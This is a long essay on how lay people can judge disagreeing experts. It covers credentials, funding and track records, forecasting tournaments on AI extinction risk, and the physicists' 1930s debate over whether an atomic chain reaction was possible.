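Someone who can't judge an expert can ask people who know the field. Degrees, professional licences and jobs at respected institutions are a convenient substitute for asking, since somebody competent presumably had to approve each one. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who is more hopeful than Levy about lay people's ability to choose experts, ranks people with a doctorate above those with a master's degree, active researchers above those who only have a doctorate, and winners of major grants and awards above them all. She says a quick web search will turn up most of this information.

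Credentials help a non-specialist rule out people who have never studied the subject, but they are much less useful when both sides have them, as is usually the case in long-running disputes. Levy gives the example of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Opponents of COVID vaccines similarly cite Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology.

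Goldman points out that a credential is itself a kind of agreement. The examiners certify that a candidate has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and accepts what they take to be the basic facts. If the examiners are wrong about those, the candidates they pass will be wrong too. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their credentials. A simpler problem is that no examiner has tested the candidate on a catastrophe. The calm engineer's licence shows that he can design a dam to the accepted standard. If the dispute is over whether the standard allows for a large enough flood, both engineers could have the same licence, and the town couldn't use it to choose between them.

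### Who benefits?

A non-specialist can often find out who pays an expert without understanding what the expert says. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't prove that funding influenced the analysts, because companies might sponsor analyses of the drugs they expect to do well. Either way, a reader should discount the favourable conclusions of company-sponsored analyses and pay extra attention to the unfavourable ones, which the sponsors presumably didn't want.

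The same reasoning applies to warnings. The worried engineer's interests should affect how much weight the town gives her warning, although they don't show whether the dam is safe. If she owns a firm that repairs dams, her false-alarm rate is probably higher than other engineers', so the town should give her warning less weight. Her warning should count for more if she works for the company that owns the dam and may lose her job for speaking.

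This test works well when only one side has something to gain. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when every available expert may be biased, or when we don't know which ones are, and suspects that this is our usual situation. Climate sceptics say that climate scientists depend on grants, and many scientists' salaries do. Levy doesn't think this is comparable to working for people who set out to mislead the public, but he doubts that someone who is seriously unsure whom to trust could establish the difference. Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole discipline. Researchers competing for funds may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders, and agreement from their colleagues then won't correct the error. This could happen both in fields that study a dangerous technology and in fields that build it.

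### Track records and the eclipse

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all, but using them seems to require already knowing the right answers.

His solution is that a statement that is esoteric today, meaning only specialists can assess it, can later become exoteric, meaning anyone can. He imagines someone predicting a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether the prediction was right, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to find out by looking up. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, people can conclude without learning any astronomy that she knows something they don't.

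Repairs work in the same way. A car owner may not know how to fix an engine but can tell whether it starts afterwards. Luck is unlikely to explain an expert's success when a problem has countless possible answers, as when engineers had to work out which series of steps would land a spacecraft on the moon. Once an expert has proved herself, her students probably know something as well, and she can say which of her colleagues are good.

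Levy's example of a mechanic who replaces a driver's brake pads shows how this goes wrong. The new pads work, which is evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads but not that the old ones needed replacing. Heeding a warning creates the same problem. If the town reinforces the dam on the worried engineer's advice and the dam stands for fifty years, she may have saved the town or wasted its money, and people who can only see that the dam is standing can't tell which.

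Sometimes the specialists can't tell who is right either, even about past deaths, which are among the easiest outcomes to count. Levy notes that researchers still disagree about whether the 2008 recession increased deaths overall. One study linked it to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, but there is also evidence that total mortality tends to fall in recessions.

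A warning of catastrophe is meant to prevent the event that would confirm it, and years without a catastrophe show only very slowly which expert is right. If a worried engineer gives a dam a 5% chance of failing each year and a calm one gives it 1%, the chance of 20 years without a failure is 36% if the worried engineer is right and 82% if the calm one is. After those 20 years, a listener who initially thought them equally likely to be right would be only about 70% confident in the calm engineer. Checking both engineers' smaller predictions, such as how much water will seep through the dam next spring, would be quicker, but someone could be good at these and bad at predicting collapses.

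### What happens when scientists follow the best records?

In *Track Records*, Huang used a computer simulation to test whether perfect records would solve the problem. A community of simulated scientists tries to work out how often a biased coin lands heads, choosing between six possible answers from 0% to 100%. In every round, each scientist tosses the coin once and updates their credences, some more accurately than others. They then mix in the average opinion of the colleagues with the best record of predicting tosses. The most selective scientists listen only to the top 5%, and the least selective to the top half. Everyone's record is public and correct, which is far better information than a real listener could expect.

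Huang compared this community with one whose members kept the same records but formed their beliefs only from their own tosses. Averaged over 600 runs, the scientists who listened to the best performers were less accurate than those who listened to nobody. The scientists their community trusted most were also much less reliably the most accurate. A scientist's standing among colleagues could therefore be a poor guide for lay people, even if those colleagues judged every record perfectly.

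This happens because the first leaders are mostly lucky. After a handful of tosses, a good record means very little, but everybody shifts their opinions towards those of the people who have one and picks up their mistakes. By the time the records are long enough to be informative, the scientists' opinions are so similar that the records can hardly separate them. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who says 70% will beat someone who says 72% by only 0.0004 points per toss on average, measured in squared error. It would take about 8,400 tosses for a lead that small to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

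When the scientists listened to nobody for the first 50 tosses, their accuracy improved greatly once they began to consult each other. Having half of them choose their informants at random helped a little. But many questions, including those about catastrophes, will never have 50 outcomes to wait for. The result also depends on how quickly trust forms. Huang discusses a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman in which scientists learn slowly whom to consult, and the community ends up relying on its most reliable members. The simulation therefore gives a good reason to be careful about an expert who became famous for one early success, but it doesn't show that track records are useless.

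### Experts outside their own field

The worried engineer might be an expert on concrete but have no special knowledge of how much rain will fall in the next ten years. If she forecasts the rain herself, she is doing what Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. On Levy's definition, this happens when an expert in one field settles a question in another by assessing the evidence personally, without relying on that field's specialists. Putting questions to those specialists or working with them isn't trespassing. Trespassing can do more harm than an amateur's speculation, because listeners may trust the expert on the strength of her reputation in her own field.

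A listener can check whether a speaker has gone beyond her expertise by comparing the fields her claim draws on with those she has worked in. The listener can also look at how she treats the other fields. If a dam engineer takes her rainfall figures from the weather service, she is staying within her own competence. If she says the weather service has got them wrong, the listener should ask what meteorologists think of her argument. Sometimes the other field is not a science. Fileva warns in *What Do Experts Know?* that supposed expert opinion often contains values from outside the expert's domain, as "The dam isn't safe enough" might.

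Ballantyne allows an exception when skills transfer, so a statistician could well find an error in a medical trial. Levy adds that an outsider may be more reliable than the insiders if a field is corrupt, but he would want clear signs of this, such as a bad record for the whole field. But judging whether a skill transfers takes some knowledge of both fields, and it can even be hard to say where a field ends. Johnny Brennan, another philosopher, classes the physicist William Happer as a trespasser for denying that humans are causing climate change. Levy replies that climate science is partly physics, so Happer's being a physicist doesn't settle whether he is trespassing.

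The accusation also assumes that another field covers the question. If nobody has studied how a society would cope with a year without its power grid, an electrical engineer who predicts mass starvation is going beyond her expertise, but so is a colleague who says people would manage. Listeners tend to notice this when an expert gives a warning but not when one offers reassurance.

### Should we give up on the problem?

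Levy concludes that we should. He thinks the five tests do pick out reliable experts, but that applying them properly takes expertise novices lack. A lay person who decides that a consensus is independent enough, or that a source of funding is harmless, is judging a specialist question, and this is at least as unreliable as an expert judging a question outside their own field. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also argues that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts.

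According to Levy, people in practice extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts the big universities believes the people those universities employ. Climate sceptics check credentials too, but they begin by trusting different institutions. The psychological evidence fits this account fairly well. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, compare Goldman's tests with the ways people assess messages, as identified in a review of the evidence by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, and the two lists look very similar. People already pay attention to past performance, majorities and incentives. They also check whether a message fits what they already believe, which makes them less likely to believe a true warning about something that has never happened.

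Levy is persuasive about the disputes he discusses, but these are an unusual sample. He says himself that if a test could easily settle a dispute, we would already have used it. The remaining disputes are therefore the ones the tests failed to settle, so they are poor evidence of how often the tests work.

He also sets a high standard. A test can be useful without settling the question. If the town thinks the two engineers equally likely to be right, and three independent tests each favour the worried one by odds of only 3 to 2, its confidence that she is right should rise from 50% to 77%. Levy's best answer would be that the tests are not independent. Credentials, consensus and reports about funding may all reach the listener through the same newspapers and universities, and if those are untrustworthy, all three tests will fail together. Track records are partly an exception, at least when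 the prediction was about something anyone could see.

Levy would change what novices encounter, rather than advise them, so that reliable sources reach more people and genuine experts are more visible than charlatans. He compares this to the trade associations and stock exchanges that developed when buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller. He admits it would be hard to do without giving governments or companies power they would be tempted to abuse.

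## Does skill in a field make someone good at forecasting its catastrophes?

An engineer who has built dams for thirty years has probably never watched one of her own collapse. Her experience makes her better at inspecting concrete, but it is less obvious whether it makes her better at forecasting a collapse. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuitive judgement deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments that exposed flawed intuitions, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were often remarkably good. They expected to disagree about many things but mostly agreed.

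### When does experience produce good judgement?

They settled on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably predict what happens next. The person also needs a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns can meet both conditions. Some of them could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, and when researchers questioned them closely, a few of the cues they relied on were missing from the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public sign that it is about to rise. Firefighters in a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding fail the second, because they have never practised on a building like it, even though it will obey the laws of physics.

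Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone meets the conditions. As a young man Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling didn't go away.

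Most professionals meet the conditions for expertise in some of their tasks but not others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors may be good with unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. The same is probably true of people who work on a dangerous technology. Someone building an AI system can change some code, run it and see what happens, perhaps several times a day. Predicting what the next version will be able to do is harder. There may be a trend to follow, but there are only a few past versions to learn from, and each forecast takes months to check.

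Forecasters get no feedback at all on an unprecedented catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Nobody knows whether valid cues exist either, since finding them would require comparing several catastrophes.

These conditions apply to intuition, but much expert work is calculation. A forecast of something that has never happened can still be reliable if it follows from well-tested regularities. The dam engineer can calculate the water pressure that would break a wall without having seen one break, because other people have tested the strength of many concrete samples. Her listeners should be more careful with her overall sense that the dam won't last the decade, which relies more on intuition.

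### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known test of expert forecasting comes from politics. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed how fundamentally eminent analysts disagreed about the course of the cold war (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. He typically gave them three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same, and asked how likely each was. By 2003 he had collected more than 82,000 forecasts, which he analysed in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

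Kahneman and Klein summarise the result as showing that these experienced and highly educated people were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers at forecasting long-term political events. They blame the environment, arguing that history is too complex to forecast and the task is therefore impossible. They ask the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

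Tetlock also tested simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue, and these beat the experts, so the events he asked about were at least partly predictable. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Tetlock's book in 2007, complained that it understated how much experts know, because Tetlock had left out questions that experts would have found too easy. Undergraduates who took part did much worse than the experts, and many of the non-specialists who kept up with the experts were themselves experts on some other region or subject. The study therefore suggests that on hard questions about the distant political future, specialists gain little from what they know beyond what a well-informed outsider knows, but it doesn't show that anybody's guess is as good as a specialist's.

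Tetlock's experts weren't forecasting how a machine would behave, so we can learn little from his results about whether a dangerous technology is possible. They are more relevant to whether governments will build it and whether regulators will keep it safe.

### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock later helped to run a similar test of forecasts about technological catastrophe. He is chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, people selected for excellent records in forecasting tournaments, who usually aren't specialists in the question they are answering. Their records came mostly from questions that would be settled within about two years.

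Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They couldn't wait until 2100 to pay, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts.

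Hadshar, in a post written with the Institute, gives the median estimates for AI:

| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 (counted as extinction) | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

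The experts' estimates for 2100 were nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Participants last changed their estimates on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so these figures reflect their views at that time.

Different expectations about when advanced AI would arrive apparently explained only a small part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or would transform the world as profoundly as if it could. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure. For extinction by 2200, these medians were 3% and 7%, so much of the remaining disagreement may have been about how quickly a disaster would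 follow.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups were supposed to pool their strengths and converge, but they didn't. The organisers reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when there was little risk of being proved wrong. They point out that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. That pattern fits their explanation, but one would also expect it from people who think that current systems are harmless and much more capable ones won't be.

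Some of the failure may have been practical. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous users, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

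### How accurate were they in the short term?

By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and they published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

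| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts look much better here, but the four events are nowhere near independent, because one general improvement in language models could have produced them all. A single surprise of this kind gives odds of perhaps 2 or 4 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. If the events were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, which would give odds of about 65 to 1.

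On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50, and the actual figure was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. Specialists in both AI and climate technology had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Optimism about progress in their own field would be enough to produce this pattern.

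Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Individual participants didn't beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend, although taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. Simple rules often do well when cues are weak, because they use them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which mechanical rules beat human judges in 63 and lost in only 8. But a rule that predicts no change can't warn of an unprecedented disaster, even though its forecasts will be correct until one happens.

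### The 2026 panel

*Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project, begun in 2025, in which the Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that the median expert was probably "substantially underestimating" progress. That seems fair, although a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five.

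The same thing nearly happened again in spring 2026. METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long each task takes a human expert. At an 80% success rate, the longest such task then took 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

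By then the superforecasters no longer seemed to expect slower progress than the experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Institute reports that they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Over nine months they had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society about twice as much as the experts had. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, defined as AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. If the panel did reach that agreement, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

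These last figures are forecasts of what other panellists will say, and answers to that kind of question have been misinterpreted before. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the organisers had asked what percentage of panellists would choose a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, then reported the answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The Institute revised its report.

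### Did the specialists know more, or start out more worried?

Superforecasters badly underestimated AI in 2022, perhaps because they earn their reputation on questions about the next year or two, where the answer is often that nothing much changes. A tournament of such questions might select people who expect too little change. Superforecasters have since caught up on the speed of progress, and their error doesn't show that the specialists were right about extinction. For AI to kill people, more has to be true than that it improves quickly. Judging by their own answers from 2022, superforecasters could accept faster progress and still put extinction by 2100 at about 1%.

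Specialists may instead have been worried before they entered the field. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 equally able students already think a technology could be catastrophic, and that 40% of them go on to study its risks, compared with 2% of the others. The field will then have 40 worried specialists and 18 unworried ones, so 69% will consider the technology dangerous even if studying it changed nobody's mind. These numbers are invented, but the tournament shows signs of similar selection. The organisers advertised for participants on a forum for the effective altruism movement, many of whose members were already concerned about AI, and *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* included questions about applicants' views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

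Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A generally pessimistic temperament or a shared belief that civilisation is fragile would explain this far better than knowledge of AI would.

Selection makes a majority among risk specialists much weaker evidence, because most of them would probably believe in the danger whether or not it was real. It doesn't show that they are wrong, since some may have entered the field because they read and understood a good argument. Selection can also create the opposite bias in companies that build the technology, since people who think it will kill everyone may prefer to work elsewhere. Surveys of AI researchers in general are a partial check, because they reach many people who didn't enter the field to study its dangers. A listener can also look for specialists who changed their minds,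 in either direction, after studying the question.

Both readings are probably partly right. The specialists' knowledge seems to have helped them forecast AI progress, but not enough to make them good at it. Selection is a more likely explanation for at least some of the gap on extinction, where they had no feedback to learn from.

### Does short-term accuracy tell us whom to trust?

Forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions has so far revealed very little about whose views on long-term risks to trust. When the Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters weren't noticeably more or less worried than the least accurate. This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-term questions, because the participants were quite similar in accuracy and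 38 questions may be too few to distinguish skill from luck.

Proven forecasting skill may not carry over to even a slightly different kind of question. Recent AI forecasting systems are an example. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems on short-range questions. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems of the time did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Questions about human extinction presumably differ from ordinary questions even more than conditional ones do.

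Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate, because hardly anyone gets practice at telling 0.1% from 0.0001%. One reader of the tournament's results noticed that when the organisers asked members of the public about extinction in odds rather than percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters are probably less swayed by the format, but the organisers hadn't tested them in the same way.

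Smaller disasters could provide some feedback. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Institute describes asking its panel about losses from cybercrime and smaller-scale AI harms as well as global catastrophe. Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens will be much less informative. The superforecasters of 2022 gave a 99.99% chance of reaching 2030 without an AI catastrophe, and the AI experts gave 99.65%. If nothing happens by then, the odds that the superforecasters are right will rise by a factor of 1.003. If nothing happens by 2050, the factor will be about 1.045, so someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right should be 51% confident in the superforecasters.

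## Who was right about the atomic bomb between 1933 and 1941, and who was believed?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction, but the physicists who argued about atomic energy in the 1930s got their answer in 1945, and their letters, notebooks and newspaper interviews record what they thought beforehand. The popular account of that argument is partly true. In it, a refugee named Leo Szilard foresaw the bomb while the great physicists scoffed, then started the American project by getting Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. But the doubters often had good reasons at the time, and Szilard was also wrong about several things.

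### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Physicists had known since the early 1900s that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy, but nobody could release it on demand. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, fired protons (positively charged particles) at lithium and split some of its nuclei in two. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts for even an energetic chemical reaction. One newspaper predicted the end of tiresome manual labour. But Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) explain in *Nuclear Fission* that nearly all the protons missed, and only about one in a hundred million split a nucleus. If each proton was accelerated through a million volts, the experimenters would have put in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

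In September 1933 Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who thought we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine, according to the New York papers. The summary in *Nature* left out that qualification and said he warned people who looked for power in the transmutation of atoms that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". The notes to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) give the *Nature* wording and a stronger one from a biography, in which Rutherford doubts that anyone will ever control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

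Only the limited claim turned out to be true. Someone who read only *Nature* might have deferred to the unlimited claim, which Rutherford never made. His other remarks suggest he meant the limited one. Around 1930 he had told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear transformations might someday matter to the country's defence. In 1936 he said in a lecture that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to make a lot of them using little energy.

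Other eminent scientists mostly shared Rutherford's doubts. In 1933 the physicist Isidor Rabi and two well-known chemists told reporters that they agreed with him about the technical limits. Einstein compared splitting atoms to shooting birds in the dark in a country with few birds. In January 1936 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". But Ernest Lawrence, who was building particle accelerators in California, thought the problem was only one of marksmanship, and Frédéric Joliot predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions when he accepted a Nobel Prize in 1935. A lay person who went with the majority would still have sided with Rutherford.

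### A chain reaction without an element

Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin for London in 1933 and had never worked on nuclei. In his memoir, transcribed from tapes made around 1960, he recalls reading about Rutherford's speech and thinking it over as he walked through London. As he crossed a street, it occurred to him that neutrons might do what protons could not. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, one split nucleus could lead to two more, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, the total would be roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

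Some neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything. A larger lump loses a smaller share of them, because doubling its width multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four. Below a certain size, which physicists call the critical mass, the reaction dies out. Szilard worked out these rules in a patent application in the spring of 1934. He thought the idea could lead to violent explosions and wanted to keep it secret. The only way to do that was to assign the patent to the government, so he gave it to the British Admiralty.

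The patent described what would happen if a suitable element existed, but Szilard didn't know of one. His first candidate was beryllium. The published atomic masses implied that its nucleus had enough energy to break apart and release a neutron, but the mass given for helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. In the application he also listed uranium and thorium among the elements with excess energy, but he didn't test them. He wanted to hire someone to examine all 92 elements, and asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000. Weizmann tried to raise the money but couldn't. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England.

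Rutherford was no more encouraging when Szilard visited him at Cambridge with a scheme for a chain reaction that used protons and alpha particles. Rutherford knew that these particles would hardly ever hit their targets, and Szilard told a friend afterwards that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office. Badash and colleagues think this visit may have turned Szilard towards neutrons, although Szilard remembered starting with them.

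In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, why so few physicists were interested in Szilard's idea. He answered that the patent required a nuclear process nobody had observed, and that it mixed one good idea with several bad ones, including chains of double neutrons, which aren't stable. Wellerstein sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea workable, and calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary". This seems fair. The physicists who turned Szilard away had sound reason to doubt the content of his argument, which depended on an element he hadn't found. Still, they had no evidence that the element didn't exist, and £2,000 was not much to pay for a search.

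By the end of 1938 Szilard had given up too. He had moved to the United States and spent two weeks testing indium, which had seemed promising because it produced more radioactive forms than it should have. Indium couldn't sustain a chain reaction either. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he couldn't make the process work. Anyone who had believed Szilard rather than Rutherford would now have had to change their mind.

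### Fission, and a proof that lasted a few hours

That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons. They expected to find radium, which is nearly as heavy as uranium, but found barium, which is little more than half as heavy. They were so surprised that they left open the possibility that a series of coincidences had misled them. Hahn wrote to his former collaborator Lise Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden, and she worked out an explanation with her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch. A uranium nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid. When it absorbs a neutron, it can stretch until its two ends, both positively charged, push each other apart. Meitner and Frisch calculated that each split would release about 200 million electron volts, and they called the process fission.

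When Frisch told Bohr that the uranium nucleus could split, Bohr struck his forehead and said they had all been fools. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons years earlier and thought they were making new, heavier elements. Teams in Berlin and Paris had studied the products since 1935 without suspecting that the nucleus was splitting. Badash and colleagues explain that in four decades of experiments, physicists had seen only small pieces come off an atom, and none was prepared to believe that a large one could. Rutherford, Einstein and Bohr hadn't copied each other, but their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because they had all made this same assumption.

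Luis Alvarez, at Berkeley, read the news of fission in a newspaper and told Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that built the bomb. Oppenheimer offered a proof that fission was impossible, based on potential barriers, the energy that the pieces of a nucleus would need before they could separate. A few hours later he saw the pulses from splitting uranium on Alvarez's oscilloscope. Within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

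Alvarez expected a good physicist to change his mind as quickly as Oppenheimer did, but the reversal is less reassuring to someone who has to rely on a physicist's word. Oppenheimer was an outstanding theorist working in his own field, yet a lay person who had asked him that morning would have heard that fission was impossible. The first experiment showed that his proof was wrong. A lay person can't usually tell whether an expert's "impossible" comes from a well-tested law or from a calculation that nobody has checked against a real nucleus.

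### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 from his friend and fellow Hungarian physicist Eugene Wigner, and saw at once that it might be the process he had been looking for. He telegraphed the Admiralty on 26 January to say he wanted to keep the patent after all. A chain reaction would be possible only if a uranium nucleus released enough neutrons when it split. If it did, Szilard wanted to hide the fact from Germany.

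Fermi, who had fled Fascist Italy and was now at Columbia University, was a leading authority on neutrons. Szilard asked Rabi, who also worked there, to talk to Fermi about secrecy. As Szilard remembered it, Fermi's answer was "Nuts!". When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was only a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could be made. Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", and that if he had pneumonia and his doctor told him he had a 10% chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

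Szilard, who was a party to the quarrel, told this story about twenty years later, so the wording may have improved over time, but the disagreement was real. Rabi, who had endorsed Rutherford's doubts in 1933, accepted Fermi's 10% estimate but objected to the conclusion Fermi drew from it. Similarly, a lay person could have deferred completely to Fermi about neutrons and still agreed with Szilard about precautions. According to Szilard, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen.

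Fermi's 10% estimate was for a chain reaction. A bomb would have needed several more things to go right, so he presumably thought it was less likely. The outcome doesn't show that 10% was wrong, although in Szilard's account Fermi gave no calculation for it.

When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested a chain reaction, Frisch concluded that there couldn't be enough neutrons, because otherwise uranium deposits would have blown up. This was a bad argument, though a clever outsider might well have found it convincing. Impurities in the ore absorb neutrons, and so does most of the uranium itself, so an intact deposit is weak evidence of what purified uranium would do.

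### March 1939 and the attempt at secrecy

Szilard had no job and no radium, so he borrowed $2,000 from an inventor, rented a gram of radium and got permission to work at Columbia for three months. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn used the radium to make a block of beryllium give off slow neutrons, and exposed some uranium to them. Any fast neutrons they detected would have to come from the uranium. They found some in one afternoon. Fermi's group soon found them too with a different experiment, as did Joliot's group in Paris. Early estimates ranged from 2 to 3.5 neutrons per fission. The correct value is about 2.5, so a chain reaction can keep going even if, on average, up to 1.5 of those neutrons escape or are absorbed without causing another fission.

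The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller argued for holding the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to science but accepted the majority view. The group asked the journal to delay printing, and Szilard's friends began asking physicists elsewhere to do the same. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had been first, and laboratories in friendly countries would share the results privately. Blackett and Cockcroft promised to support the plan in Britain. Bohr doubted it would work but went along with it.

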